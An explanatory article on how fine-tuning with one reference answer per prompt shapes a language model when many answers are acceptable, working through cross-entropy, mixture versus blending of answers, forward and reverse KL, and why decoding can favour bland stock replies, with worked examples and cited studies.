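# Training a language model by imitation when a prompt has many good answers

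## What does fine-tuning on one reference answer per prompt do?

In supervised fine-tuning, developers take a pretrained language model, which has learned to predict text from a very large collection of documents, and train it further on a smaller set of prompts with written answers. Training makes the model more likely to produce each written answer, called the reference, when given its prompt. Developers use this method to get models to follow instructions, keep to a format or call software tools.

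Datasets usually hold one reference answer per prompt. This suits a question about the capital of the United States better than a request for advice, a story or code, where many different answers would be good and competent writers would not all choose the same one.

### From tokens to a training loss

A language model handles text as tokens, units from a fixed vocabulary that may be whole words or fragments. Zeng, Viano and colleagues (2026), in *Aligning Large Language Models with Human Feedback*, a tutorial on the mathematics of this kind of training, give the example of "learning", which can be one token or can split into "learn" and "-ing". Given a prompt x and the part of the answer that already exists, the model assigns a probability to every token in the vocabulary as the next one. The probability of a whole answer y, with tokens y₁ to yₘ, is the product of these:

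p(y | x) = p(y₁ | x) × p(y₂ | x, y₁) × … × p(yₘ | x, y₁, …, yₘ₋₁)

This is the autoregressive factorisation. It follows from the rules of probability, so any distribution over answers can be written this way, however many kinds of answer it contains. The products are tiny, which is one reason to work with logarithms. An answer of 100 tokens, each with probability 0.8, has a probability of about two in ten billion.

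Fine-tuning adjusts the model's parameters θ to make the following quantity small, averaged over all pairs of prompt and reference:

L(θ) = − [log p(y₁ | x) + log p(y₂ | x, y₁) + … + log p(yₘ | x, y₁, …, yₘ₋₁)]

This is the cross-entropy loss. A reference token to which the model gave probability 0.9 adds about 0.1 to the loss, and one given probability 0.1 adds about 2.3. Minimising the loss is the same as maximum likelihood, which means choosing the model that makes the references most probable. It also minimises the forward KL divergence from the writers' distribution to the model's, a measure of mismatch that is large when the model gives low probability to answers the writers tend to write. During training the model always sees the reference's own earlier tokens, even where it would have produced different ones. The survey *Large Language Model Post-Training* (2026) calls this by its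 standard name, teacher forcing, and warns that behaviour that looks sound when the model continues curated openings can prove brittle when it continues its own.

A language model computes a raw score, or logit, for each token and converts the scores into probabilities. A fine-tuning update raises the logit of the reference token and lowers every other token's logit in proportion to its current probability, so the logits of plausible alternatives fall more than those of nonsense tokens. Li, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Preserving Diversity in Supervised Fine-Tuning of Large Language Models*, give an example with four tokens whose probabilities are 0.4, 0.3, 0.2 and 0.1, where the third is the reference. The update raises the third logit by 0.8 and lowers the others by 0.4, 0.3 and 0.1, all multiplied by the learning rate. In their other example, training on "coffee" in the sentence "I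 like coffee" lowers the logit of "tea". The calculation treats each prompt's logits as independent of other prompts' logits, but in a real network the prompts share parameters, so an update for one also changes the answers to others.

### Why this is imitation

Fine-tuning on one reference answer per prompt is a form of imitation learning called behaviour cloning. The learner receives a fixed record of what an expert did in various situations and trains to predict the expert's action from the situation. Here the situation is the prompt plus the answer so far, and the action is the next token. The expert, or demonstrator, may be one writer or many. The learner cannot try its own answers and get feedback on them.

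The loss doesn't include a score either. Each training pair contains a prompt and an answer somebody wrote, with no label for what makes the answer good and no list of other answers that would have been as good. *What Broke & Why* (2026), a practical account of training after pretraining, says imitation "cannot reach anything you can only judge."

In *Beyond Imitation*, however, Li, Vu and colleagues (2025) prove that the fine-tuning loss is a special case of inverse Q-learning, a method for inferring rewards from behaviour, so a fine-tuned model also contains an implicit score for each token. They extracted that score and trained further on it, and the resulting models beat the original fine-tuned ones on instruction-following benchmarks. So the references contain more usable information than a model gets by just copying them. But the score is inferred from the references the model saw,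 so it adds no separate evidence about good answers that nobody wrote down.

### The acceptable set, and one draw from it

The acceptable set of a prompt is all the answers that would count as good. *Learning to Answer from Correct Demonstrations* (Joshi, Li and colleagues, 2025) writes this set as σ(x) and defines it through a reward function that gives 1 to a correct answer and 0 to any other. The paper points out that a mathematics question can have millions of valid solutions that reach the same result but differ in approach, wording, spacing and punctuation.

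Everyday prompts allow even more good answers. The sample data from Zeng and colleagues includes a student's question about how to answer a professor's email on a late assignment. The reference answer is advice to apologize politely and give a new date, along with a draft. A shorter draft would also work, as would a reply that first asks why the work is late. *Spectrum Tuning* (Sorensen, Newman and colleagues, 2025) puts the number of valid outputs for a story at thousands or more. *Escaping the Mode Lottery* (Amin, Yin and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a request for a function that sorts a list. The answer could use a merge sort, an insertion sort or a library call, each with any choice of variable names.

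Prompts with many good answers are common. In *Artificial Hivemind*, Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025) used GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, to classify requests that real users had sent to a chatbot. It labeled 26,070 as allowing several valid answers and 8,817 as allowing only one, so about three in four were open-ended. The fraction is rough because the requests were short and in English, and the researchers' process reworded ambiguous ones.

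For an open-ended prompt, a single reference answer is one sample from the distribution of answers that writers would give. Chance, or the habits of whoever supplied the data, determines which kind of answer the model is trained on. Amin and colleagues call this a "mode lottery", where a mode is one distinct kind of answer.

Suppose ten writers each give an acceptable answer to the same prompt: "My flatmate never cleans the kitchen. What should I do?" Six give direct advice and start with the token "Talk", as in "Talk to her this week, before you get angrier." The other four ask a question before they advise and start with "Have", as in "Have you told her that it bothers you?" After the first token, the wording differs even within each group.

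A dataset with one reference per prompt keeps only one of the ten answers. If that answer is chosen at random, it is direct advice with probability 0.6 and a question with probability 0.4. Suppose it is direct advice. The record then contains only the request and one string that opens with "Talk". It does not show that four writers asked a question or that the split was six to four, so a reader could not tell whether asking first is a bad idea or was just not recorded. The loss on this pair alone is lowest when the model gives that exact string probability 1.

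In practice, the model trains on many such pairs. If a dataset has 1,000 different requests for advice, and a random member of the same ten writers answers each one, then about 600 references will give advice directly and about 400 will start with a question. A model that treats the requests as alike can learn this split from the whole dataset, even though no single prompt shows it. Amin and colleagues make the same point about large, repetitive datasets, where near-duplicate prompts partly substitute for several references to one prompt. But the model can't learn the split this way for a request that is unlike the others. If nine in ten writers would respond to some unusual quarrel by asking a question first, the dataset still has only one reference as evidence of how they would respond.

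### Three different goals

Whether losing the other nine answers matters depends on what the model is for. There are three possible purposes, and people arguing about fine-tuning can easily switch between them without noticing.

If the goal is to reproduce the writers' distribution, the model should give direct advice in 60% of draws and ask a question in 40%. Sorensen and colleagues call this distributional alignment. Anyone who wants a model to represent the spread of opinion in a population needs this.

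One possible objective is for the model to always give an acceptable answer, no matter which one. Joshi and colleagues argue that this is the true objective in most question-answering systems, since a user who wants a problem solved needs one good solution and doesn't need the model to reproduce the habits of the people who wrote the training data.

If the goal is to cover the acceptable set, the model should be able to produce many different good answers, including kinds that none of the ten writers chose, but how often it produces each kind does not matter. Sorensen and colleagues mention users who want to pick the most interesting of several stories or test every plausible hypothesis.

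The flatmate example pulls the three apart:

| What the model does over many draws | Writers' distribution | One acceptable answer | Coverage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always gives the same direct advice | fails | succeeds | fails |
| Gives 60% direct advice and 40% questions, in the writers' own range of wordings | succeeds | succeeds | only the part the writers used |
| Gives direct advice, questions and draft messages to the flatmate in equal shares | fails | succeeds | wider than the writers' |

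If one of the ten writers gives bad advice, a model that reproduces the writers faithfully will give bad advice one time in ten. Meeting the goal of reproducing the writers therefore means failing the goal of giving good advice.

The goals also differ in how hard they are to learn. Joshi and colleagues construct an extreme case in which there are infinitely many questions and every answer to every question is correct. A model then needs no training data to give an acceptable answer, but no amount of data is enough for it to reproduce a particular writer's distribution of answers, because that writer may have an arbitrary habit for each new question. A claim that fine-tuning on single references harms a model, or that a remedy repairs the harm, is therefore incomplete unless it specifies which goal the model is being judged against.

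### How the answer is drawn from the model

The trained model is a probability distribution, and a decoding procedure uses it to choose the text a user sees. Sampling draws each token at random according to its probability. A temperature setting T first raises each probability to the power 1/T and rescales the results so that they sum to 1. Suppose the model has learned the writers' split exactly and gives "Talk" 0.6 and "Have" 0.4 as the opening token. A temperature of 1 leaves these probabilities unchanged, 0.5 changes them to about 0.69 and 0.31, and 2 changes them to about 0.55 and 0.45.

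Greedy decoding is the limit as the temperature falls to zero. It takes the most probable token at every step, which does not guarantee the most probable answer as a whole. Here it always opens with "Talk", so users never see an answer that opens with a question, even though the model gives that opening a probability of 40%. Researchers who find a model repetitive therefore have to report their decoding settings. Sorensen and colleagues, for instance, drew 100 answers per prompt at temperature 1 to measure variety, but decoded greedily to measure accuracy on multiple-choice questions.

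Decoding also qualifies the claim in *What Broke & Why* that a model which imitates a demonstrator can at best become as good as the demonstrator. The claim fits a faithful copy sampled at temperature 1. But suppose nine writers open sound advice with "Talk" and a tenth opens bad advice with "Ignore". Greedy decoding from the faithful copy never opens with "Ignore", so it can do better than the average writer, though hardly better than the best.

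### Where the stage stands now, and who writes the references

Fine-tuning on references is seldom the last step. *Rufus-Air* (Chang, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) describes an open recipe from Amazon in which it is the first of eight stages. The later stages use reinforcement learning, which trains the model on scores for its own output. The first stage is still large, making three passes over 9.01 million examples, and Chang and colleagues argue that it builds capability rather than just preparing the model for later stages. Their results support this for competition mathematics. Immediately after fine-tuning, the model scored 90.8 on the AIME 2025 exam, compared with 84.2 for the fully trained release from the base model's developer. On GPQA, a test of scientific knowledge, it scored lower than that release, 68.2 to 73.9.

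Chang and colleagues took every reference for the recipe from public datasets, several of which contained answers written by a language model. *Grove MoE* (2025) gives the usual reason for not commissioning human answers, which is that human-written data is scarce and costly. It describes a pipeline in which several language models propose answers and filters discard the weak ones. For *Muse Glimmer 30B* (2026), Meta used its larger Muse Spark model to write fine-tuning examples of handling private information carefully.

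When a model generates the reference answers, the "writer" is the model together with its decoding settings. *Towards Resource-Efficient LLMs* (2026) describes a common procedure that keeps each prompt but replaces the original answer with one sampled from a larger teacher model at a fixed temperature. Suppose that, on requests for advice, the teacher gives the first word "Talk" a probability of 0.6 and "Have", which begins a question, 0.4. At temperature 1, about four in ten of its references will open with a question. With greedy decoding, none will, so the student will be fine-tuned only on answers that start with "Talk".

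## Does maximum likelihood blend conflicting answers?

A model trained on writers who disagree can reproduce their disagreement in two ways. In a mixture, it gives direct advice about the kitchen in some samples and asks a question in others. In blending, it combines features of both kinds of answer in a single answer. Blending two good answers can produce a bad one, while mixing them cannot. Much of the evidence that imitation blends its demonstrators comes from robotics and driving, where the claim is correct for one common loss function.

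### Squared error and the tree

Ke, Choudhury and colleagues (2019), in *Imitation Learning as f-Divergence Minimization*, consider demonstrators who avoid a tree by turning left half the time and right half the time. A learner that outputs one steering value and trains with squared error drives into the tree. To see why, write a left turn as −1 and a right turn as +1. If the learner outputs m, its average loss is

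½(m + 1)² + ½(m − 1)² = m² + 1

which is smallest at m = 0, straight ahead. The value with the smallest average squared error is always the mean of the demonstrations, and here the mean is an action that nobody took. If 60% of the demonstrators turned left, the mean would be −0.2, which is still nearly straight ahead.

Training with squared error is also a form of maximum likelihood. If the learner's distribution is a bell curve of fixed width centred on m, the negative log-probability of a demonstrated action a is a constant times (a − m)², plus another constant. Letting the width vary doesn't help, because the best bell curve then has mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and about 68% of its draws fall between the two turns. The crash comes from restricting the learner to single-peaked distributions, which can't put most of their probability on both sides of the tree and little in the middle.

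Datres, Rodriguez and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Multimodality in Generative Behavioral Cloning*, give a robot arm as another example. Several settings of the joints can bring the hand to the same point, but the average of two of those settings may bring it somewhere else. *Diffusion-2BC* (2026), a study of autonomous driving, adds that conflicting actions in a dataset are not always labelling mistakes, so cleaning the data would not always remove the problem.

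Researchers disagree about how often this happens in practice. *Much Ado About Noising* (Pan, Anantharaman et al., 2025) compared squared-error policies with generative ones, which sample an action from a learned distribution, on 28 robot benchmarks. With the same network architecture, the generative policies were more than 5% better on only a few tasks, mostly ones that needed high precision. In one task, a robot pushes a T-shaped block, and at some positions going left is as good as going right. At those positions, all the generative policy's sampled trajectories went to one side. Replacing each sampled action with the mean of 64 samples lowered the success rate only from 0.97 to 0.95.

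Datres and colleagues likewise found little conflict between demonstrated actions in standard simulation benchmarks. The arithmetic in the tree example still holds, but these results show that a dataset thought to contain many conflicting demonstrations can have few real conflicts at any one observation. The flatmate request does contain a real conflict, because its wording doesn't settle whether a writer should advise or ask.

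### Cross-entropy and the writers' frequencies

No token lies halfway between "Talk" and "Have", so a language model cannot output their average. It can only divide its probability between them.

Suppose a model trains on all ten answers to the flatmate request. Let q be its probability for "Talk" as the first token and 1 − q its probability for "Have". Six references open with "Talk" and four with "Have", so the average loss at the first token is

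L(q) = −0.6 log q − 0.4 log(1 − q)

Setting the derivative to zero gives 0.6/q = 0.4/(1 − q), so q = 0.6. The loss is 0.673 there and 0.693 at q = 0.5. It rises to 0.984 at q = 0.9 and grows without limit as q approaches 1, because the model would then give the four questions zero probability.

The same result follows from the size of the individual updates. Each "Talk" reference pushes the logit of "Talk" up by 1 − q, and each "Have" reference pushes it down by q. The average push is 0.6(1 − q) − 0.4q = 0.6 − q, which is zero at q = 0.6. Li and colleagues object that cross-entropy keeps moving probability to the reference token until every alternative has none. That happens when a context has only one reference or all its references agree, but when references conflict, their pushes cancel once the model's probabilities match the writers' frequencies.

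For any number of tokens, let pᵢ be the share of writers who use token i and qᵢ the model's probability for it. The average loss splits as follows:

−Σ pᵢ log qᵢ = −Σ pᵢ log pᵢ + Σ pᵢ log(pᵢ/qᵢ)

The sum of −pᵢ log pᵢ depends only on the writers' frequencies, so training cannot change it. The remaining sum is the forward KL divergence, which is never negative and is zero only when the model's probabilities equal the writers' frequencies.

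Yuan, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Are Human-Aligned Models Models of Humans?*, fine-tuned Qwen and Llama models on human answers from Reddit and Stack Exchange, with several answers to each question. Some runs weighted every answer equally, while forty others gave some answers extra weight at random. All forty gave lower probability to unseen human answers than the equally weighted runs did, as one would expect if training fits the answer frequencies it is given.

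The rest of an answer has to fit its first token, and an autoregressive model achieves this by conditioning each token on the ones before it. After "Talk", only the six references that begin with "Talk" are relevant, so the second-token probabilities that maximize likelihood are the frequencies among those six. Suppose four of them continue with "to". The model then gives "Talk to" a probability of 6/10 × 4/6 = 4/10. At each later token, the numerator of one fraction cancels the denominator of the next, so a complete answer that one writer gave has probability 1/10. Any string that nobody wrote has probability zero, including "Talk you told her that it bothers you?"

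An autoregressive model therefore mixes its writers rather than blending them, provided that it can represent their distribution exactly, training finds that distribution, and the model receives its own earlier choices as input. A driving policy that sampled left or right afresh at every moment, with no record of its last choice, could start left and then swerve right. The basic generative policy in *Diffusion-2BC* may be an example. It could express both left and right decisions but was inconsistent in complex city driving without a set route.

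### "Danke schön", "Vielen Dank" and the direction of the divergence

Blending returns when no available model can match the writers. Which wrong distribution training then chooses depends on the measure of mismatch. With p(y) for the probability that a writer gives answer y, and q(y) for the probability that the model does, the two standard measures are

forward KL: KL(p‖q) = Σ p(y) log [p(y)/q(y)]

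reverse KL: KL(q‖p) = Σ q(y) log [q(y)/p(y)]

*f-GAIL* (2020), a paper on imitation learning, points out that forward and reverse KL weight answers differently. Forward KL weights each answer by how often the writers give it, and is infinite if the model gives zero probability to something a writer wrote. Reverse KL uses the model's frequencies instead, and is infinite if the model ever produces something no writer would write. When the model can match the writers exactly, both divergences are zero at the match, so the choice between them does not affect the ideal solution.

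Gu, Bradbury and colleagues (2017), in *Non-Autoregressive Neural Machine Translation*, give a small example of a model that cannot match the people who wrote its training data. They wanted a network that translates faster by producing all the words of a sentence at once, with no word depending on the others. In German, "Thank you" can be "Danke schön" or "Vielen Dank". A model that picks the two words independently cannot allow both translations without also allowing "Danke Dank" and "Vielen schön", which are wrong.

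Suppose half the translators write "Danke schön" and half write "Vielen Dank". Let a be the model's probability for "Danke" as the first word, and b its probability for "schön" as the second. It gives "Danke schön" the probability ab and "Vielen Dank" the probability (1 − a)(1 − b). The average cross-entropy loss is

−½ log(ab) − ½ log[(1 − a)(1 − b)] = −½ log[a(1 − a)] − ½ log[b(1 − b)]

A product of the form a(1 − a) is largest at a = ½, so the loss is smallest when a and b are both ½. Each of the four word pairs then has probability 0.25, and the model outputs a wrong pair half the time. The forward KL divergence here is log 2, or about 0.69.

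Minimising reverse KL instead produces a model that always gives the same correct answer. Reverse KL is infinite if the model gives "Danke Dank" or "Vielen schön" any probability, so a(1 − b) and (1 − a)b must both be zero. The only solutions are a = b = 1, which always gives "Danke schön", and a = b = 0, which always gives "Vielen Dank". Both have a reverse KL of log 2.

| Translation | Translators | Forward-KL optimum | Reverse-KL optimum (one of two) |
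|---|---|---|---|
| Danke schön | 0.5 | 0.25 | 1 |
| Vielen Dank | 0.5 | 0.25 | 0 |
| Danke Dank | 0 | 0.25 | 0 |
| Vielen schön | 0 | 0.25 | 0 |

Ke and colleagues found the same contrast in their imitation experiments. Learners trained on forward KL interpolated between the demonstrators' actions, while learners trained on reverse KL settled on one of them. They argue that for many tasks it is enough to learn one good behavior, such as one way around a tree. That is true if the goal is to produce one acceptable answer, but not if it is to reproduce the demonstrators' distribution or cover all the acceptable answers.

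Ke and colleagues also note that forward KL has no explicit penalty for output that no demonstrator would produce. It does penalize such output implicitly, because any probability the model gives to it is taken from the demonstrated answers. If a share ε of the model's draws are answers that no writer gives, the forward KL divergence is at least −log(1 − ε). In the translation example, ε is ½ and the divergence is log 2, which equals this minimum. A model with a small enough forward divergence over whole answers can therefore only rarely blend answers. But in the example, no model that chooses each word independently can get the divergence below log 2.

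Gu and colleagues tried to fix the problem by having the network first predict how many German words each English word would produce. These counts did not distinguish "Danke schön" from "Vielen Dank", because "Thank" produces two words and "you" produces none in both translations. They therefore also trained on a teacher model's more uniform translations and added a reverse-KL term to the loss.

An autoregressive model has no such difficulty with this sentence. It gives "Danke" and "Vielen" probability 0.5 each, then always follows "Danke" with "schön" and "Vielen" with "Dank", so its forward divergence is zero.

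### What can bring blending back in a language model

Ordinary autoregressive language models are limited in the next-word distributions they can represent. A model typically summarises the text so far in a vector of d numbers, and computes each token's logit as the dot product of this vector and a fixed vector for that token. *Breaking the Softmax Bottleneck* (2017) proves that if d is too small for the variety of next-word distributions in the language, then whatever the model's parameters, its probabilities will be wrong in at least one context.

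A case described in *Revisiting the Architectures like Pointer Networks* (2023), which draws on earlier work by Chang and McCallum, shows how this could produce a kind of blend. The vectors for "king", "queen", "man" and "woman" tend to form a parallelogram, in which king + woman = queen + man. If the parallelogram is exact, the logits obey the same equation in every context. The probabilities must then satisfy

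P(king) × P(woman) = P(queen) × P(man)

Suppose half the references continue a sentence with "king" and half with "woman". The equation rules out giving those two words 0.5 each and "queen" and "man" zero. Independence imposes the same constraint on the four German word pairs, so the forward-KL optimum is again 0.25 for each word, and half the draws are "queen" or "man". Real word vectors form parallelograms only approximately. The limit affects only disagreements that involve particular groups of related words, and there is no particular reason to think it applies to "Talk" and "Have".

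For chat models, generalisation to new prompts is probably the more important cause of blending. The earlier derivation assumed that the model trains on all ten answers to the prompt it later receives. In practice, it seldom trains on more than one answer to a prompt, and users send prompts that are not in the data.

Suppose that in the training data direct advice is always curt and answers that open with a question are always warm. One model might learn that tone depends on the opening, while another might learn the opening and the tone separately for each training prompt. Both can fit the training data equally well, since each prompt has only one answer. On a new request, the second model may choose the opening and the tone independently, each at its overall frequency. If 60% of the training answers are curt direct advice and 40% are warm questions, it would give warm direct advice 24%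 of the time (0.6 × 0.4) and curt questions another 24%. Almost half its answers would combine features that no writer combined, even though each feature appeared at the right rate.

Such a combination isn't always bad. Warm, direct advice may be better than anything the ten writers wrote. The combination becomes harmful when one feature depends on another, as when an answer asks whether the flatmate knows about the problem and then continues as if the user had said yes. Pretraining probably prevents the crudest of these mistakes, because a model trained on a lot of coherent text has already learned something about what can follow a question.

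Smoothness can also cause blending. Datres and colleagues study policies that turn random noise into an action through a smooth function. If some noise values lead left and others right, the function must either change very sharply between them or map some noise values to intermediate actions that no demonstrator took. A language model avoids this problem because it draws each token from a list, so it can produce "Talk" or "Have" without producing anything in between. But its probabilities still change gradually as the prompt and the answer so far change, so it is hard for the model to give one exact string a high probability and all very similar strings none.

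### Ten translators for each sentence

In *Analyzing Uncertainty in Neural Machine Translation*, Ott, Auli and colleagues (2018) ran an early direct test of whether cross-entropy training captures several valid answers. They examined translation networks trained on 35.5 million English–French and 4.5 million English–German sentence pairs, in which an English sentence typically has only one translation. They hired ten translators to write ten new translations for each of 500 sentences, so they could compare the range of the models' output with that of humans.

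For single words, the experiment supported the mixture result. The researchers chose ten common words, replaced each one throughout the training data with one of two substitutes at a fixed rate, and trained a new model. Samples from that model used the substitutes at close to the same rate as the data, whatever the rate was, as with the 60/40 split in the flatmate example. Beam search, which looks for a highly probable sentence instead of sampling, used the more common substitute more often than the data did.

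Ott and colleagues also found an English sentence that appeared almost 800 times in the French training data, a note in a parliamentary record that the President had cut off the speaker. It had 36 translations, and the model's probabilities for them closely matched their frequencies. This is good evidence of what cross-entropy does when one prompt has many references, although it comes from a single short sentence.

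The model fitted whole sentences less well. The researchers used BLEU, a score from 0 to 100 for overlapping words and phrases, to measure how similar two translations of the same sentence are. Two human translations into French scored 44.5 on average, while two samples from the model scored 28.6. For German, the scores were 32.1 and 24.2. Some valid paraphrases score low on BLEU, but that affects the human pairs too, so the gap suggests that the model spread its probability over a wider range of sentences than the translators used.

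The extra range contained many poor translations. In French, 200 samples scored 39.1 on average when each was compared with the closest of ten human translations, while the most probable sample scored 64.1. But the samples covered more of the human range, matching 7.4 of the ten translations on average, compared with 1.9 for the five best results of beam search.

Small errors at each token could account for much of this pattern. If a model gives 1% of its probability at every step to tokens that no translator would use there, about 63% of 100-token samples will contain at least one such stray token (1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰), even though word frequencies will look almost perfect. A stray token isn't necessarily a mistake or a blend, so low similarity between samples doesn't by itself show that the model combined different human translations.

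A further experiment by Ott and colleagues comes closer to showing blending. Between 1.1% and 2.0% of the "translations" in their training data were copies of the English source. To study this noise, they took a clean English–German dataset and replaced some of the German sentences with copies of the English at chosen rates, which gave the data two very different kinds of answer. When copies were rare, the trained model produced too few exact copies. It also produced partial copies, which overlapped heavily with the English but did not reproduce it in full. The training data contained no partial copies. Exact and partial copies together occurred at the same rate as copies in the training data.

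So the model learned how often to copy, but it spread part of that probability over sentences between a copy and a translation. When copies were common, it produced too many exact ones. Ott and colleagues suggest that the probability spreads because a smooth function has difficulty concentrating it on one exact string, but they did not test this explanation. The networks were convolutional translation models from 2018, without the broad pretraining of current language models, so the size of the effect may differ in current models.

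### Evidence from current language models

Two studies from September 2026 test related claims on newer models. Skobelev, Fithian and Han (2026), in *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs*, measured how often two independent answers to the same prompt match, or how similar they are on average, and compared this with the same measure for people. They fine-tuned four models of 2 to 4 billion parameters on answers to three large social surveys. Before fine-tuning, three of the four typically repeated answers 1.6 to 2.9 times as often as the respondents did. With enough training data, all four came close to the human level.

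On programming problems, the ratio of similarity among model solutions to similarity among human solutions ranged from 0.74 to 1.64 before fine-tuning, so some models varied more than people and others varied less. Fine-tuning moved the ratio towards 1 from both directions. Skobelev and colleagues also prove that the gap between model and human similarity is at most the square root of the forward KL divergence, so a model close to the writers' distribution must have about the right amount of variety.

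A model can still blend answers while showing the right amount of variety. In the earlier example, two independent German translators give the same phrase half the time. A model that gave "Danke Dank" on half its draws and "Vielen schön" on the other half would repeat itself as often as the translators agree, but it would always be wrong. The survey results are even less informative about blending, because an answer that just selects an option has no separate parts to combine.

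Yuan and colleagues used free-form answers, where blending is possible. Before fine-tuning, their models wrote longer and less varied answers than people did. Fine-tuning on several human answers per question, weighted equally, brought both the average length and the variation between answers to the same question closer to those of human answers. This also happened when they trained a model on Reddit answers and tested it on Stack Exchange, or the reverse. But they caution that a model can match a population's mixture of answers without behaving like any one person in it. For example, if people's short answers tend to be blunt and their long ones friendly, a model could match the spread of both length and tone but make its short answers friendly and its long ones blunt.

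No experiment from 2025 or 2026 appears to count such wrong pairings in the answers of fine-tuned language models. Such an experiment would need several human answers to each prompt, labels for features that tend to occur together, and a comparison of how often each combination appears in the human answers and in the model's samples. It would also need quality judgements, because a new combination, such as a curt question about the flatmate, may not be wrong.

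## Why can the most likely answer be a bland one?

A model can match the distribution of its writers' answers exactly and still give users an answer that few of the writers gave. This can happen when the decoding procedure selects the single most probable string. Specific answers are worded in many ways, which divides the probability among the versions, while a stock phrase tends to be worded the same way every time.

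### One stock answer against thirty specific ones

Suppose a hundred writers answer the flatmate request. Ten write exactly "It depends on your situation." The other ninety give thirty different pieces of specific advice, with three writers giving each one. A model that has learned this distribution gives the stock answer a probability of 10% and each specific answer 3%. The stock answer is the most likely answer, although 90% of the writers wrote something else.

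Maximum likelihood training has worked as intended here, and sampling at temperature 1 gives specific advice 90% of the time. But lower temperatures favor the stock answer. If all 31 answers begin with different tokens and each first token determines the rest, lowering the temperature to 0.6 raises the stock answer's share from 10% to 20%, and lowering it to 0.2 raises the share to 93%.

In this example, ten people wrote the stock answer word for word, and the model retains all thirty specific answers without blending them. The bland answer therefore doesn't come from averaging, although *Generating Informative and Diverse Conversational Responses via Adversarial Information Maximization* (2018) attributes bland replies to an objective that makes models "average out" the training data.

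Length adds to the effect, because every extra token multiplies an answer's probability by a number below 1. A 20-token answer whose tokens each have probability 0.8 has a probability of about 1.2%. A four-token answer whose tokens each have probability 0.5 has a probability of about 6.3%, so it is more likely overall even though each of its tokens is less likely.

Greedy decoding picks the most likely next token, not the most likely whole answer, so it can miss the stock answer. It finds the stock answer if the specific answers all start with different tokens, because "It" then has a probability of 10% and every other first token has 3%. But if eighteen of the specific answers start with "Talk" and the other twelve with "Have", the first-token probabilities are 54% for "Talk", 36% for "Have" and 10% for "It". Greedy decoding then starts with "Talk" and ends on a specific answer with a probability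 of 3%, less than a third of the stock answer's. Even four specific answers with the same first token would be enough to prevent the stock answer, because their combined probability is 12%.

A wider search can undo this. Beam search with a width of three keeps the three most probable partial answers at each step, so it keeps all three openings. If the specific answers all differ at the second token, "It depends" has a probability of 10% and every other two-token opening has 3%, so the wider search finds the blander answer.

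### "I don't know" in dialogue systems

Chat systems built in the mid-2010s had this problem in an extreme form. In *A Diversity-Promoting Objective Function for Neural Conversation Models*, Li, Galley and colleagues (2015) trained a network on 20 million pairs of lines from film subtitles and decoded with a beam size of 200. Its top reply to each of "What are you doing?", "what is your name?" and "How old are you?" was "I don't know." For the last question, "Twenty-five" was also a candidate but ranked much lower.

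"I don't know" occurs in only 0.45% of the sentences in that training data, yet four stock phrases, including "I don't know" and "Oh my god", made up 32% of the replies the network generated. Li and colleagues attribute this at least partly to split probability, since generic replies are frequent in the data while any particular specific reply is rare.

Their remedy scores a reply by its mutual information with the prompt, which measures how much more probable the prompt makes the reply than it would be otherwise. For a prompt x and a reply y,

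score(y) = log p(y | x) − log p(y) = log [p(x, y) / (p(x) p(y))]

where p(y) is the reply's probability across all prompts. Suppose "It depends on your situation" has a probability of 10% for the flatmate request and 5% across all requests for advice. Its score is log 2, or about 0.7. A specific answer about kitchens, with 3% here and 0.01% overall, scores log 300, or about 5.7, and wins easily.

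A weight λ controls the size of the penalty:

score(y) = log p(y | x) − λ log p(y)

With λ at 0 this is ordinary likelihood, and in the example the specific answer overtakes the stock one once λ passes about 0.19. By Bayes' theorem, the weighted score ranks replies in the same order as

(1 − λ) log p(y | x) + λ log p(x | y)

which rewards replies from which one could guess the prompt. *Teaching Machines to Converse* (2020) gives the intuition: "I don't know" can follow almost any question, so it is little help in guessing which question came before it.

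Despite the paper's title, Li and colleagues used this objective only when decoding, with models trained by ordinary maximum likelihood. The first version of the formula penalises fluent text as well as generic text and tended to select ungrammatical replies, so they limited the penalty to the first few words. For the second version, they generated a long list of candidates in the usual way and reranked it with another model, which predicted the message from the reply. Reranking can't help if every candidate is bland.

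On Twitter conversations, the reranking version raised BLEU, the word-overlap score, from 4.31 to 5.22. The number of distinct word pairs per generated word rose from 0.107 to 0.270. Greedy decoding of the unmodified model reached 0.148, so it too was more varied than the wide beam, as the "Talk" example would suggest. On film dialogue, BLEU rose from 1.28 to 1.74 with the first version and to 1.44 with the second. (The paper prints the second gain as 28.2%, but its own scores give 12.5%.)

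Human judges preferred the reranked Twitter replies to the baseline's by a small average margin, but Li and colleagues had told them to favour replies that were more specific to the conversation. Specific replies also aren't always relevant. The first version of the remedy produced "I'm the only one in the world" in reply to "I'm losing my grip".

### The most likely translation

Translation leaves less freedom than conversation, but the most probable output can still be a poor guide to what a model has learned. Eikema and Aziz (2020), in *Is MAP Decoding All You Need?*, drew 1,000 samples per sentence from models that translate between English and German, Nepali or Sinhala. On held-out sentences from the training data, the distinct translations in these samples together accounted for 16.4% to 57.8% of the model's probability on average, depending on the language pair. On test sentences for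 Nepali and Sinhala, they accounted for less than 1%, and all 1,000 samples were different for 52% to 87% of those sentences, depending on the translation direction.

For the Nepali and Sinhala test sentences, beam search's output appeared among the 1,000 samples less than 9% of the time. Stahlberg and Byrne had earlier found that the true most probable translation is often an empty string, but when Eikema and Aziz found an empty string among their 1,000 samples, it usually occurred only once. They conclude that a fault in the most likely output is weak evidence of a fault in the distribution or in maximum-likelihood training. In length and word choice, their samples mostly resembled human translations more closely than beam search's output did.

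*Making the Most of your Model* (2024) accepts that the most likely output is a bad target but looks for a different reason. Low probability alone can't make an answer bad, since each good specific answer in the flatmate example is less likely than the stock one. Something must make the bad answer more likely than each of the good ones, such as its shortness or its fixed wording.

Nor do Eikema and Aziz recommend using one random sample. On METEOR, a measure of similarity to a reference translation, single samples averaged 22.4 on the test sentences and beam search 28.6. They propose minimum Bayes risk decoding, which draws S samples and chooses the candidate h that is most similar to them on average:

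(1/S) Σ u(yₛ, h)

Here yₛ is a sample and u is a measure of similarity. With 30 samples this scored 28.8, about the same as beam search.

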